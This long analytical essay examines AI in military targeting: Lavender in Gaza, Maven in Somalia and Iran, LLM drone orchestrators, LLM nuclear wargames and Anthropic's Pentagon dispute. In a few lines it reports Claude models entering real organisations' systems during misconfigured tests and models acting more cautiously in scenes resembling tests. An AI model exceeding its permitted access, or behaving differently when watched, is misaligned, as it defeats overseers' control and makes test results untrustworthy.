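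Bias may also be the wrong word, since by the officers' account the army had told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. An officer who distrusted the scores would have had no better evidence to use, and training him to be more sceptical would have achieved little. B. also told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier grieving for a friend killed two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. He could be right that a grieving officer working alone would have made more mistakes than Lavender. But this is an argument for using both the score and an independent check, since their mistakes would often differ.

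### The military's account

The Israeli military describes a different process in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024). It says that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people eligible for attack. The military says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own, stricter directives, and that commanders must weigh the expected military advantage of every strike against the expected harm to civilians.

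The military gave a fuller explanation in June 2024, which *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* summarises. The military said its data tools improve intelligence, reduce mistakes and "do not generate orders for strikes". The explanation also covered Habsora, or the Gospel, a separate system that suggests buildings and other structures as targets.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did during a few weeks of 2023. Both accounts could be accurate. B. said that permission to bomb a man was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so even in his version another stage followed the 20-second check.

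The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said that his team had a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had such a tool before the war, but much weaker evidence of how officers used Lavender in October 2023, for which the public still depends mainly on the six anonymous sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

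The documentary *NAZA*, released in September 2026, has added witnesses but little independent confirmation. Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, and it features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that much of the film's material had already appeared in print, some of it in Abraham's own articles. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* argues that the witnesses do not all corroborate one another, because they discuss different subjects, and that the film offers no independent verification. David Israel's *Israeli lawyer seeks Shin Bet probe into identities of soldiers* (2026) reports the military's reply that people, not AI, decide which targets to strike, and that nobody can verify who the witnesses are.

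The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* argues that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers who prepared early assessments, and that the film treats these assessments as final decisions to strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some participants were involved in final authorisation. Targeting records could settle the dispute, but the military has not released them.

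### How much of the harm came from misreading

Most of the civilians killed in the strikes that the officers described would have died even if the model had identified every target correctly. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. They also said that it preferred to attack the men at home, usually at night, with unguided bombs that could destroy the whole building. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target's phone arrived at his home. The military rejects this account too, saying that it does not set acceptable civilian harm by category and that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided.

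One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. Suppose the military bombs 100 houses, each containing one target and ten civilians, and kills everyone inside. If Lavender has misidentified ten of the targets, the strikes kill 1,010 civilians, including those ten men. Perfect identification would have saved the ten men and the 100 other people in their houses, about 11 per cent of the civilian dead. The other 900 would still have died, because Lavender had correctly identified the targets in their houses.

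AI may have had a larger effect on the number of attacks. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI allowed the army to produce targets by the thousand and to present mass bombing as a series of separate, legally defensible decisions. Even if each strike is more accurate, the greater number of strikes may then kill more people. But it is difficult to know what the army would have done without AI. Ben Daniel cites an Israeli newspaper's report that, two days into the war, the prime minister asked why the army had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, he answered that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have bombed heavily without any list of names. The names may have had more effect on which houses the army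 hit and how willing officers were to approve the strikes.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Researchers have tried to measure how targeting software affected civilians in one other campaign. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Laura Nolan left Google over, trained algorithms to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Like Lavender, it supports human decisions and does not fire weapons.

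*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study by the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, opens with a strike in Syria in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm, and his two friends died. He says all three were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it and what they were doing.

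The study focuses mainly on Somalia. Relying on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Shabibi writes that the software arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces. The number of American strikes that Maven aided is still classified, so Shabibi's argument relies on timing rather than a comparison of strikes with and without Maven. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The version The Intercept co-published, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

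This counts against the claim that the software has already been shown to protect civilians. It is much weaker evidence that the software harmed them, because other things changed at about the same time. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 American strikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 during Donald Trump's first four, an increase from 6 a year to about 55. Even if each strike had remained as dangerous to civilians as before, the yearly harm would have risen about ninefold.

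The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an attack on 1 April 2018, four months after Maven reached Somalia. It killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a lift in a pickup truck. Members of an American task force watched live video and logged each adult male who got in or out, but mistook the woman and child for one man. The Pentagon's investigation found that some of the staff were inexperienced. The strike also took place under looser rules of engagement that the Trump White House had approved. Inexperienced people working under looser rules could have made the same mistake without AI, so the date alone does not show that AI was to blame.

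The casualty figures are also disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* reports that the US military's Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170 in 103 suspected incidents. The size of any increase therefore depends heavily on which count a researcher uses.

It would be better to compare civilian deaths per strike before and after December 2017, which would remove the effect of a president who ordered more strikes. But this could hide harm that AI did cause, because Maven was meant to speed up targeting. If Maven allowed the task force to find and attack twice as many vehicles, with the same number of deaths per strike, it would have doubled the deaths, but the comparison would show no change. A fair test would need the classified records of which strikes used Maven, so that those strikes could be compared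 with similar ones carried out under the same rules without it. It would also need to establish how many of the strikes would never have happened without the software.

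## Language models that interpret orders and battlefield reports

Lavender gave officers a number without reasons. A language model can give reasons in plain English, and several companies want commanders to direct groups of armed vehicles through one. The model would turn an order into tasks, send them to the vehicles and interpret their camera footage. Its training text covers funerals, ambulances and surrender, which a recogniser with three classes can't represent. But it may misinterpret the order or describe something that isn't there.

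Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model computes a raw score for every word or part of a word it could output, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, as in the ambulance example. It adds one of the more likely candidates to the text and repeats the process. A vision-language model also takes in pictures, and a vision-language-action model outputs commands for a machine.

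According to Krishnan and Ting (2026), a drone in 2014 carried out a few hand-written flight routines, and its operator made the decisions. By 2026, a drone could run a vision and language model on board, so its operator could use words to describe a goal or an object in the video.

The Pentagon wants something similar for whole fleets. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for many vehicles at once. The general in charge wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus (DIU, 2026). In November the contest was still running, and the department planned to publish results only at the end, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

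### Scout AI's demonstration

Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, released a film of an orchestrator called Fury on 18 February 2026. Scout AI (2026) says that Fury ran one ground vehicle and several drones on real terrain in central California, without a script, computer graphics or manual control. According to NextGen Defense, the film shows several ground vehicles, rather than one, moving into hidden positions and launching drones, which searched for the target. One drone then attacked it while another watched and produced a report.

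Earlier systems mostly followed "if this, then that" rules that engineers wrote in advance. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* explains that a commander could instead tell Fury to "find the red vehicle", and Fury would work out how, perhaps by sending other drones as scouts. Fury takes in each vehicle's technical manual and outputs commands in the format that vehicle accepts.

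| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| State the objective | The commander |
| Turn it into a plan | Fury |
| Approve the plan | The commander, before the mission began |
| Keep each vehicle stable and moving | The vehicle's existing software |
| Identify the target vehicle | One of the drones |
| Redirect the other vehicles and order the next steps | Fury, under an operator's supervision |
| Approve the strike itself | The announcement does not specify |
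| Assess the damage | Fury |

The missing entry matters most because the commander approved the plan before any drone had identified the target vehicle. Unless somebody gave a second approval, nobody approved the attack on that particular vehicle. Scout AI says a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", but it's unclear whether the operator had to approve the attack or could only monitor it and intervene.

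According to the announcement, Fury also enforces limits on timing and on who has authority to do what. A separate program would enforce these limits more reliably, because an error in Fury's plan could also affect its check of the plan. But even a separate program might not catch a command to attack the wrong lorry, because that command has the same format as a command to attack the right one.

The film is good evidence that Fury can complete such a mission. Scout AI does not report the number of attempts or failures, so the film does not show how often Fury succeeds.

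### What broad knowledge might add

Fury builds on existing language models. Scout AI intends it first for logistics and later for autonomous weapons, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted by OODA Loop. Collin Otis, the company's chief technology officer, compared training the model to training soldiers, who arrive at 18 or older with a general education. He thinks it is easier to teach military skills to a model that already has broad knowledge.

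Shown the scene from Sharkey's story of the coffin, a vision-language model could output "men carrying a coffin, probably a funeral" even if its developers had never planned for funerals.

Language may help even more with the purpose of a mission. In Nolan's example of the tank column, a commander could tell an orchestrator to leave the tanks alone until they reached the ravine. The commander would still make the judgement, but could change it with one sentence instead of a new target profile.

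Tests of such models give some support to both sides. In the experiments described earlier, Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people on rotated objects, but other models did badly on pictures that broke the usual associations between objects. Knowing which objects usually appear together helps a model interpret an ordinary street, but may mislead it after bombing has changed the scene. Neither test used military images or let a model control a vehicle.

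Training a language model for military use may also narrow what it knows. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that developers train on many kinds of terrain but validate only in temperate Europe. Repeated adjustments fit it to Europe, and it then does badly in tropical places that its training had covered. A language model tuned on one army's exercises could lose some of its broad knowledge in the same way.

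General knowledge also doesn't supply the facts of a particular case. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also imagine a border patrol system that misinterprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire. A language model could define a warning shot correctly and still make this mistake, because a shot that misses on purpose may look and sound just like one that misses by accident. To tell them apart, the model would need information about what the other side intended, which is in neither the camera footage nor the training text.

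### An order with two meanings

People leave a great deal out of orders because they expect the listener to fill it in. "Stop the red lorry at the bridge" could mean blocking the road or destroying the lorry. "At the bridge" could describe where the lorry is now or where it should be stopped. If two red lorries are in view, the listener can't tell from the order which one is meant.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "destroy" and 0.4 to "block the road". If it always acts on the likelier meaning, it will destroy the lorry every time, although four in ten of the commanders who used those words wanted a roadblock. It should ask for clarification whenever

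chance of misunderstanding × harm from acting on the wrong meaning > harm from the delay

If wrongly destroying a lorry counts as 100 units of harm and a short delay as 2, the model should ask whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 2 per cent. At 40 per cent, the expected harm from guessing is 40 units, far more than the harm from the delay. But a commander under fire might count the delay as 50 units, and then the model should guess under the same rule. The rule also works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. A model that gave "destroy" a probability of 0.99 but was right only six times in ten would not ask.

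Scout AI's approval step could catch some of these errors if the plan is specific. A commander would probably approve a plan to "neutralise the vehicle at the bridge" because it sounds like what he said, but it repeats the ambiguity of his order. He could more easily spot a mistake in a plan to explode a drone against the second lorry from the left. Automation bias makes errors harder to catch, since a commander who has approved fifty sensible plans may hardly look at the next one.

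Some companies and officials hope to avoid the problem by using language models only to translate commands. OpenAI's technology was part of at least two successful entries in the Pentagon's contest. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials also wanted generative AI to translate commands and not to control the drones' behaviour. Later phases of the contest include finding targets and attacking them.

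This limit is useful because it leaves the model fewer decisions. But if a commander says "the second lorry" and the model translates this as "lorry 3", it has changed the target without any targeting authority. One of the entries placed OpenAI's software in a box called "Orchestrator" between the operator and the machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on what a system's role is called. They would apply extra oversight to any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises and a person makes the decision. A translator that can change the target would arguably qualify.

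### Invented details

Like the recogniser that had no class for an ambulance, a language model has to output something at each step, and a likely continuation may be false. If a camera shows a lorry under a tarpaulin, and reports about such lorries in the training text usually mention rockets, the model may add rockets to its description. New Atlas raises the concern that drones could fabricate plans "detached from reality" and insist on carrying them out.

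A made-up detail in a report is harder to spot than a strange label because it fits the rest of the sentence. Other drones' reports may also seem to confirm it. Suppose three drones film the lorry, and each uses a model that wrongly reports rockets in 10 per cent of such cases. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they run the same model and have similar views, they may nearly always make the error together, and all three could be wrong in almost one case in ten. An orchestrator that summarised this as "rockets, confirmed by three drones" would make weak evidence seem about a hundred times stronger than it was. Operators at three Patriot sites reassured one another in much the same way before the F/A-18 was shot down.

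The damage report has the same weakness. If Fury mistakes a tractor for the target and then assesses the strike, it may report that the target was destroyed, which is the kind of record Yusef feared. A simple precaution is to store the original video with each report and have someone watch it, preferably before reading the model's description, and then compare the two.

### Practice or war

A language model can also produce output suited to an exercise when the situation is real. "False belief" is a convenient name for this, although the model may only be continuing a text that resembles an exercise. For example, an order to treat every vehicle on the range as hostile is harmless in an exercise but dangerous if it is still in the model's instructions when the unit deploys.

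The high base rate of exercises makes this worse. Suppose a unit runs 990 exercises and ten real missions a year, with similar briefings. A model that relied only on past frequency would put the chance that any given briefing was for an exercise at 99 per cent. That estimate would be well calibrated over the year, but the model would judge all ten real missions to be almost certainly exercises.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. Weapon designers should therefore not rely on the model or a software setting to establish that nobody can get hurt, and in an exercise they can remove the warhead instead.

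The opposite error, treating a real situation as more serious than it is or an exercise as real, is less dangerous when the warhead has been removed, but it still affects the evidence from tests. If a model acts more cautiously in scenes that resemble tests, good test results are weak evidence of how it will act in a war. Testers would have to make exercises and missions look alike to the model, which also makes it more likely to confuse them.

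### Language models in nuclear wargames

In an early experiment, published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the governments of rival nations in a simulation. The models they tested, now long out of date, all escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer language models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, through simulated nuclear crises. Two models faced each other and chose their actions turn by turn from a numbered scale, on which 725 was an "Expanded Nuclear Campaign". In one scenario, each side feared a first strike by the other. In others, a rising power threatened to overtake its rival.

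The same model could behave very differently from one game to the next. On the fourth turn of a first-strike game against Gemini, Claude identified the escalatory spiral in its reasoning and chose to de-escalate. On the fifth turn of a power-transition game against another copy of itself, it chose the expanded nuclear campaign. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended scenarios, which allowed its opponents to escalate without consequence, and it tended to lose.

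Payne interprets this using the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's idea of "escalation dominance", which a side has if it can force the other to retreat by credibly threatening to go one level higher. In one game, a model with 74 per cent power against its opponent's 43 per cent reasoned that its larger arsenal gave it this advantage. Payne concludes that the games confirm Kahn's insight that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, as long as the escalation stays under control.

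That conclusion is about which strategy won in the simulation, where the designer sets the penalty for launching a nuclear strike. If the penalty is too low, escalation will look like a good strategy, much as a misspecified reward made attacking a building site look like one. The games are better evidence of how models reason about a crisis in words than of whether that reasoning would work in a real crisis.

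The wargames are even weaker evidence about weapons. An orchestrator chooses which drone goes to which crossroads and has no option to start a nuclear war. The model in a wargame receives a written crisis and a list of dramatic choices, and its training text contains many thrillers and strategy books in which crises escalate. No real lives depend on its choice. A fielded system might have different instructions, a person approving each strike, or a rule to hold fire when in doubt, and any of these could change the result in either direction. To learn how often Fury would attack the wrong vehicle, testers would have to run Fury through hundreds of mock missions, with ambiguous orders and civilians present, and count its errors.

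### Anthropic and the Department of War

Doubts about the reliability of language models became part of a contract dispute in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave it until 27 February to drop them, and it refused on 26 February. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. This chronology comes from an appeal court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

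Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that the military, not a company, should make operational decisions, but says Anthropic's two exceptions concern broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026).

The department mainly argues that it should be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, without a private vendor dictating the uses, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains. Its lawyers added that Anthropic might keep hidden access to its models after delivery, and that officials could not trust the company to protect the models' integrity. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, also said that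 Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account.

The two main arguments can both be right. The department could agree that Claude is too unreliable to run an autonomous weapon and still not want a supplier to make the final decision about when it is reliable enough. Testing how often Claude would misidentify a target could not settle who should set the acceptable rate.

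Anthropic's position never ruled out taking part in war. In March the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the contest, that Anthropic submitted a proposal during the negotiations. The bid may be consistent with Anthropic's stated limits, since software that passes on an operator's commands is not a fully autonomous weapon. But the contest's later phases included attacks, and an orchestrator that starts by translating commands could come close to the use Anthropic prohibits.

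The courts have split because the department relied on two designations under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled the first one illegal. She found that Anthropic had no back door into models deployed in national security systems and that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier, but that Claude was "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box'" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September a federal appeal court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Neither ruling decided whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

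Anthropic asked the full appeal court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

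## Kabul 2021 and Minab 2026: when people misread the scene

Soldiers and analysts also misread scenes, so judging a learning weapon's mistakes requires knowing how often people make similar ones. In August 2021, American forces watched an aid worker's car in Kabul for about eight hours, decided he was a bomber, and killed him and nine of his relatives. In February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, southern Iran, because a military database still listed it as part of a naval base. Based on the public evidence, people were mostly to blame for both strikes, although some of the staff who prepared the Iranian targets had trusted software to catch their errors.

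### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Commanders expected another attack, and intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. On the morning of 29 August, analysts saw a white Corolla stop at a compound they had linked to Islamic State, and drones followed the car.

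The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. He gave colleagues lifts and loaded containers of water, which the people watching thought were explosives. They were also suspicious of an ordinary computer bag. In the afternoon he pulled into the courtyard of his home, and a drone fired a missile at the car. The law professor Crootof (2026) recalls in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that seven of the ten dead were children.

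The Pentagon first claimed that the strike had prevented an attack, then admitted on 17 September that it had been a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review. In November he blamed errors in carrying out the strike, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, but he said a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice. He recommended assigning someone on the team to challenge everyone else's interpretation.

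Watching for longer can make confirmation bias worse. Suppose analysts start with a 10 per cent chance that a car belongs to a bomber, or odds of 1 to 9. As with the phone changes in Gaza, each act they see should multiply the odds by how many times more often a bomber would do it than an ordinary driver. If ordinary drivers load containers and stop at houses as often as bombers do, the multiplier is 1, and the chance stays at 10 per cent however long the analysts watch. But if they treat each act as twice as likely for a bomber, five acts multiply the odds by 32 and raise the estimate to 78 per cent, and eight hours of video can contain many more than five. A computer would make the same mistake if it had learned the wrong multiplier, for instance from footage with too few ordinary drivers.

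### A school on a list of military sites

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based partly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figure of 156 deaths and an independent count of 157. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

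The school stood on land that had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. The school had its own website, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database, which still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

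It is unclear how old the targeting data were. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. According to Aydogan, CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old. Images from 2019 should have shown the painted walls already visible in 2018. The images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough, or people may have looked at a school and not recognised it. The error would resemble the one in Kabul only in the last case.

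The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, so many fixed sites went unchecked. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school, though Bloomberg could not establish whether a review would have saved it.

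In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) said that using outdated intelligence failed to meet the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces had relied on unverified intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site and had known there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Bloomberg's account of the old classification does not mention a commander, but both accounts could be true if the intelligence placed him at the naval base and the database still listed the school as part of it.

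The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials were planning in October to hold back their report until after the November elections, although the department said the investigation was still going on.

### What AI contributed at Minab

Critics blamed AI within days, partly because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the news. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) disagreed, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They told him the compound was a deliberate target, meaning planners had chosen it in advance, probably for a list the military had built up over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and people check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before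 a strike. If they notice something odd, they can use computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but nobody has established whether anyone did so for Minab. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search might have revealed the school.

Bloomberg later reported a larger role for software. Staff entered the site, with its outdated classification, into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 kinds of data. The site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software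 was to blame.

CNN's sources said instead that the Pentagon's target-development platform did produce alerts that old information needed checking, but that commanders who wanted to move quickly set them aside. Perhaps the alerts appeared in one program while the staff who expected warnings were using another. But if the commanders saw the alerts and ignored them, automation bias is a poor explanation, because they overrode the software.

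No public account shows that a learned model classified the school as military. People had labelled the compound that way years before. The role of Claude, which worked with Maven, is also uncertain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. That is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said Maven helped to identify the campaign's most important targets, but this does not show who or what proposed the school as a target.

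The evidence does support the smaller claim that Maven left people less time to notice an old mistake, because it cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that some of its users expected it to detect such mistakes for them.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This could be a good use of AI. Suppose ten of 1,000 listed sites are now civilian. If the software flags nine of them, along with 5 per cent of the others, staff have about 59 sites to examine. At an hour each, one person could finish in six ten-hour days, compared with 100 days for the whole list. But one civilian site would remain on the list, and staff might be less likely to check it because the software had not flagged it.

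### A platoon leader's mistake

Being close to the fighting does not prevent such errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khost, eastern Afghanistan, in August 2009. He was leading a platoon of Army Rangers who had been fighting for 20 hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

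Ramos could hear unease in his squad leaders' voices, which no sensor on the ridge was designed to detect. But he had to take his snipers' word for what they saw through their scopes. The reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, because men who know the enemy is approaching are more likely to see a moving figure as an enemy.

He thinks the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. But by his own account, all the information he had supported the same conclusion, so the software would have needed more data, such as the exact position of every Ranger, to find a contradiction.

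Ramos opposes letting a machine make the final decision in close ground combat. He writes that a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers use behaviour and social cues to tell which. He thinks computers only compare the scene with patterns they have learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter, but the Patriot shootdowns suggest that he is too optimistic about their use in the air.

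His own story does not fit his argument well, because human judgement failed in it. It better supports something else he values, human accountability. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine could have done.

### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, drew nearly the opposite lesson from human error in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), arguing that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can hold fire until the target is confirmed, because its army can accept losing it. It also feels no anger or wish for revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

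He proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program to block any attack that broke the rules written into it. He did not claim that existing robots were good enough, and he later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet a high standard.

He also argued that people under stress fit what they see to the event they expect, which psychologists call scenario fulfilment. His example was the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Crootof attributes the shootdown mainly to automation bias, because the ship's Aegis system displayed the airliner with a fighter's symbol. But the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while members of the crew wrongly reported that it was descending towards them.

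Arkin's argument about self-preservation applies less well to Kabul. The drone's operators could have waited without risk to themselves. They feared for the troops at the airport, and a fearless robot with orders to protect those troops would have faced the same choice between waiting and firing. Fear had nothing to do with the outdated database at Minab.

One reply to Arkin is Scharre's point about copies that share a flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a wrongful attack on any day. Together they will make about ten a day, and almost never more than 25. Then suppose 1,000 copies of a machine all make a wrongful attack on one day in 200, when the weather triggers a flaw, and none on other days. The machines average only five wrongful attacks a day, but they make 1,000 on each day the flaw is triggered.

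Machines also fail where people would not. A soldier who can recognise a person walking will also recognise one turning somersaults, but a machine may not. Hehir (2026) overstates the problem in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* by writing that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish a fighter from a child or recognise surrender. A recogniser may well distinguish a child from an adult in a clear picture. But such errors are still a weakness in Arkin's governor, which, like any rule against attacking civilians, depends on the recogniser's labels.

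### Comparing the error rates

Neither side can show whether people or AI make more mistakes in war. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he writes have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. That comparison works because people count the miles and crashes for both, whereas armies publish no equivalent of miles.

Experts cited by Crootof studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. To work out how often soldiers misidentify people, we would also need to know how many times they decided whether to fire. If there were 1,000 misidentifications, the error rate would be 1 per cent over 100,000 decisions but 10 per cent over 10,000. Nobody has published the number of decisions, which would have to include the times soldiers correctly held their fire.

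Even the use of AI may go unrecorded. Airwars recounts that after American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's technology chief said machine learning had helped identify the targets. But according to Hehir, when pressed about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI.

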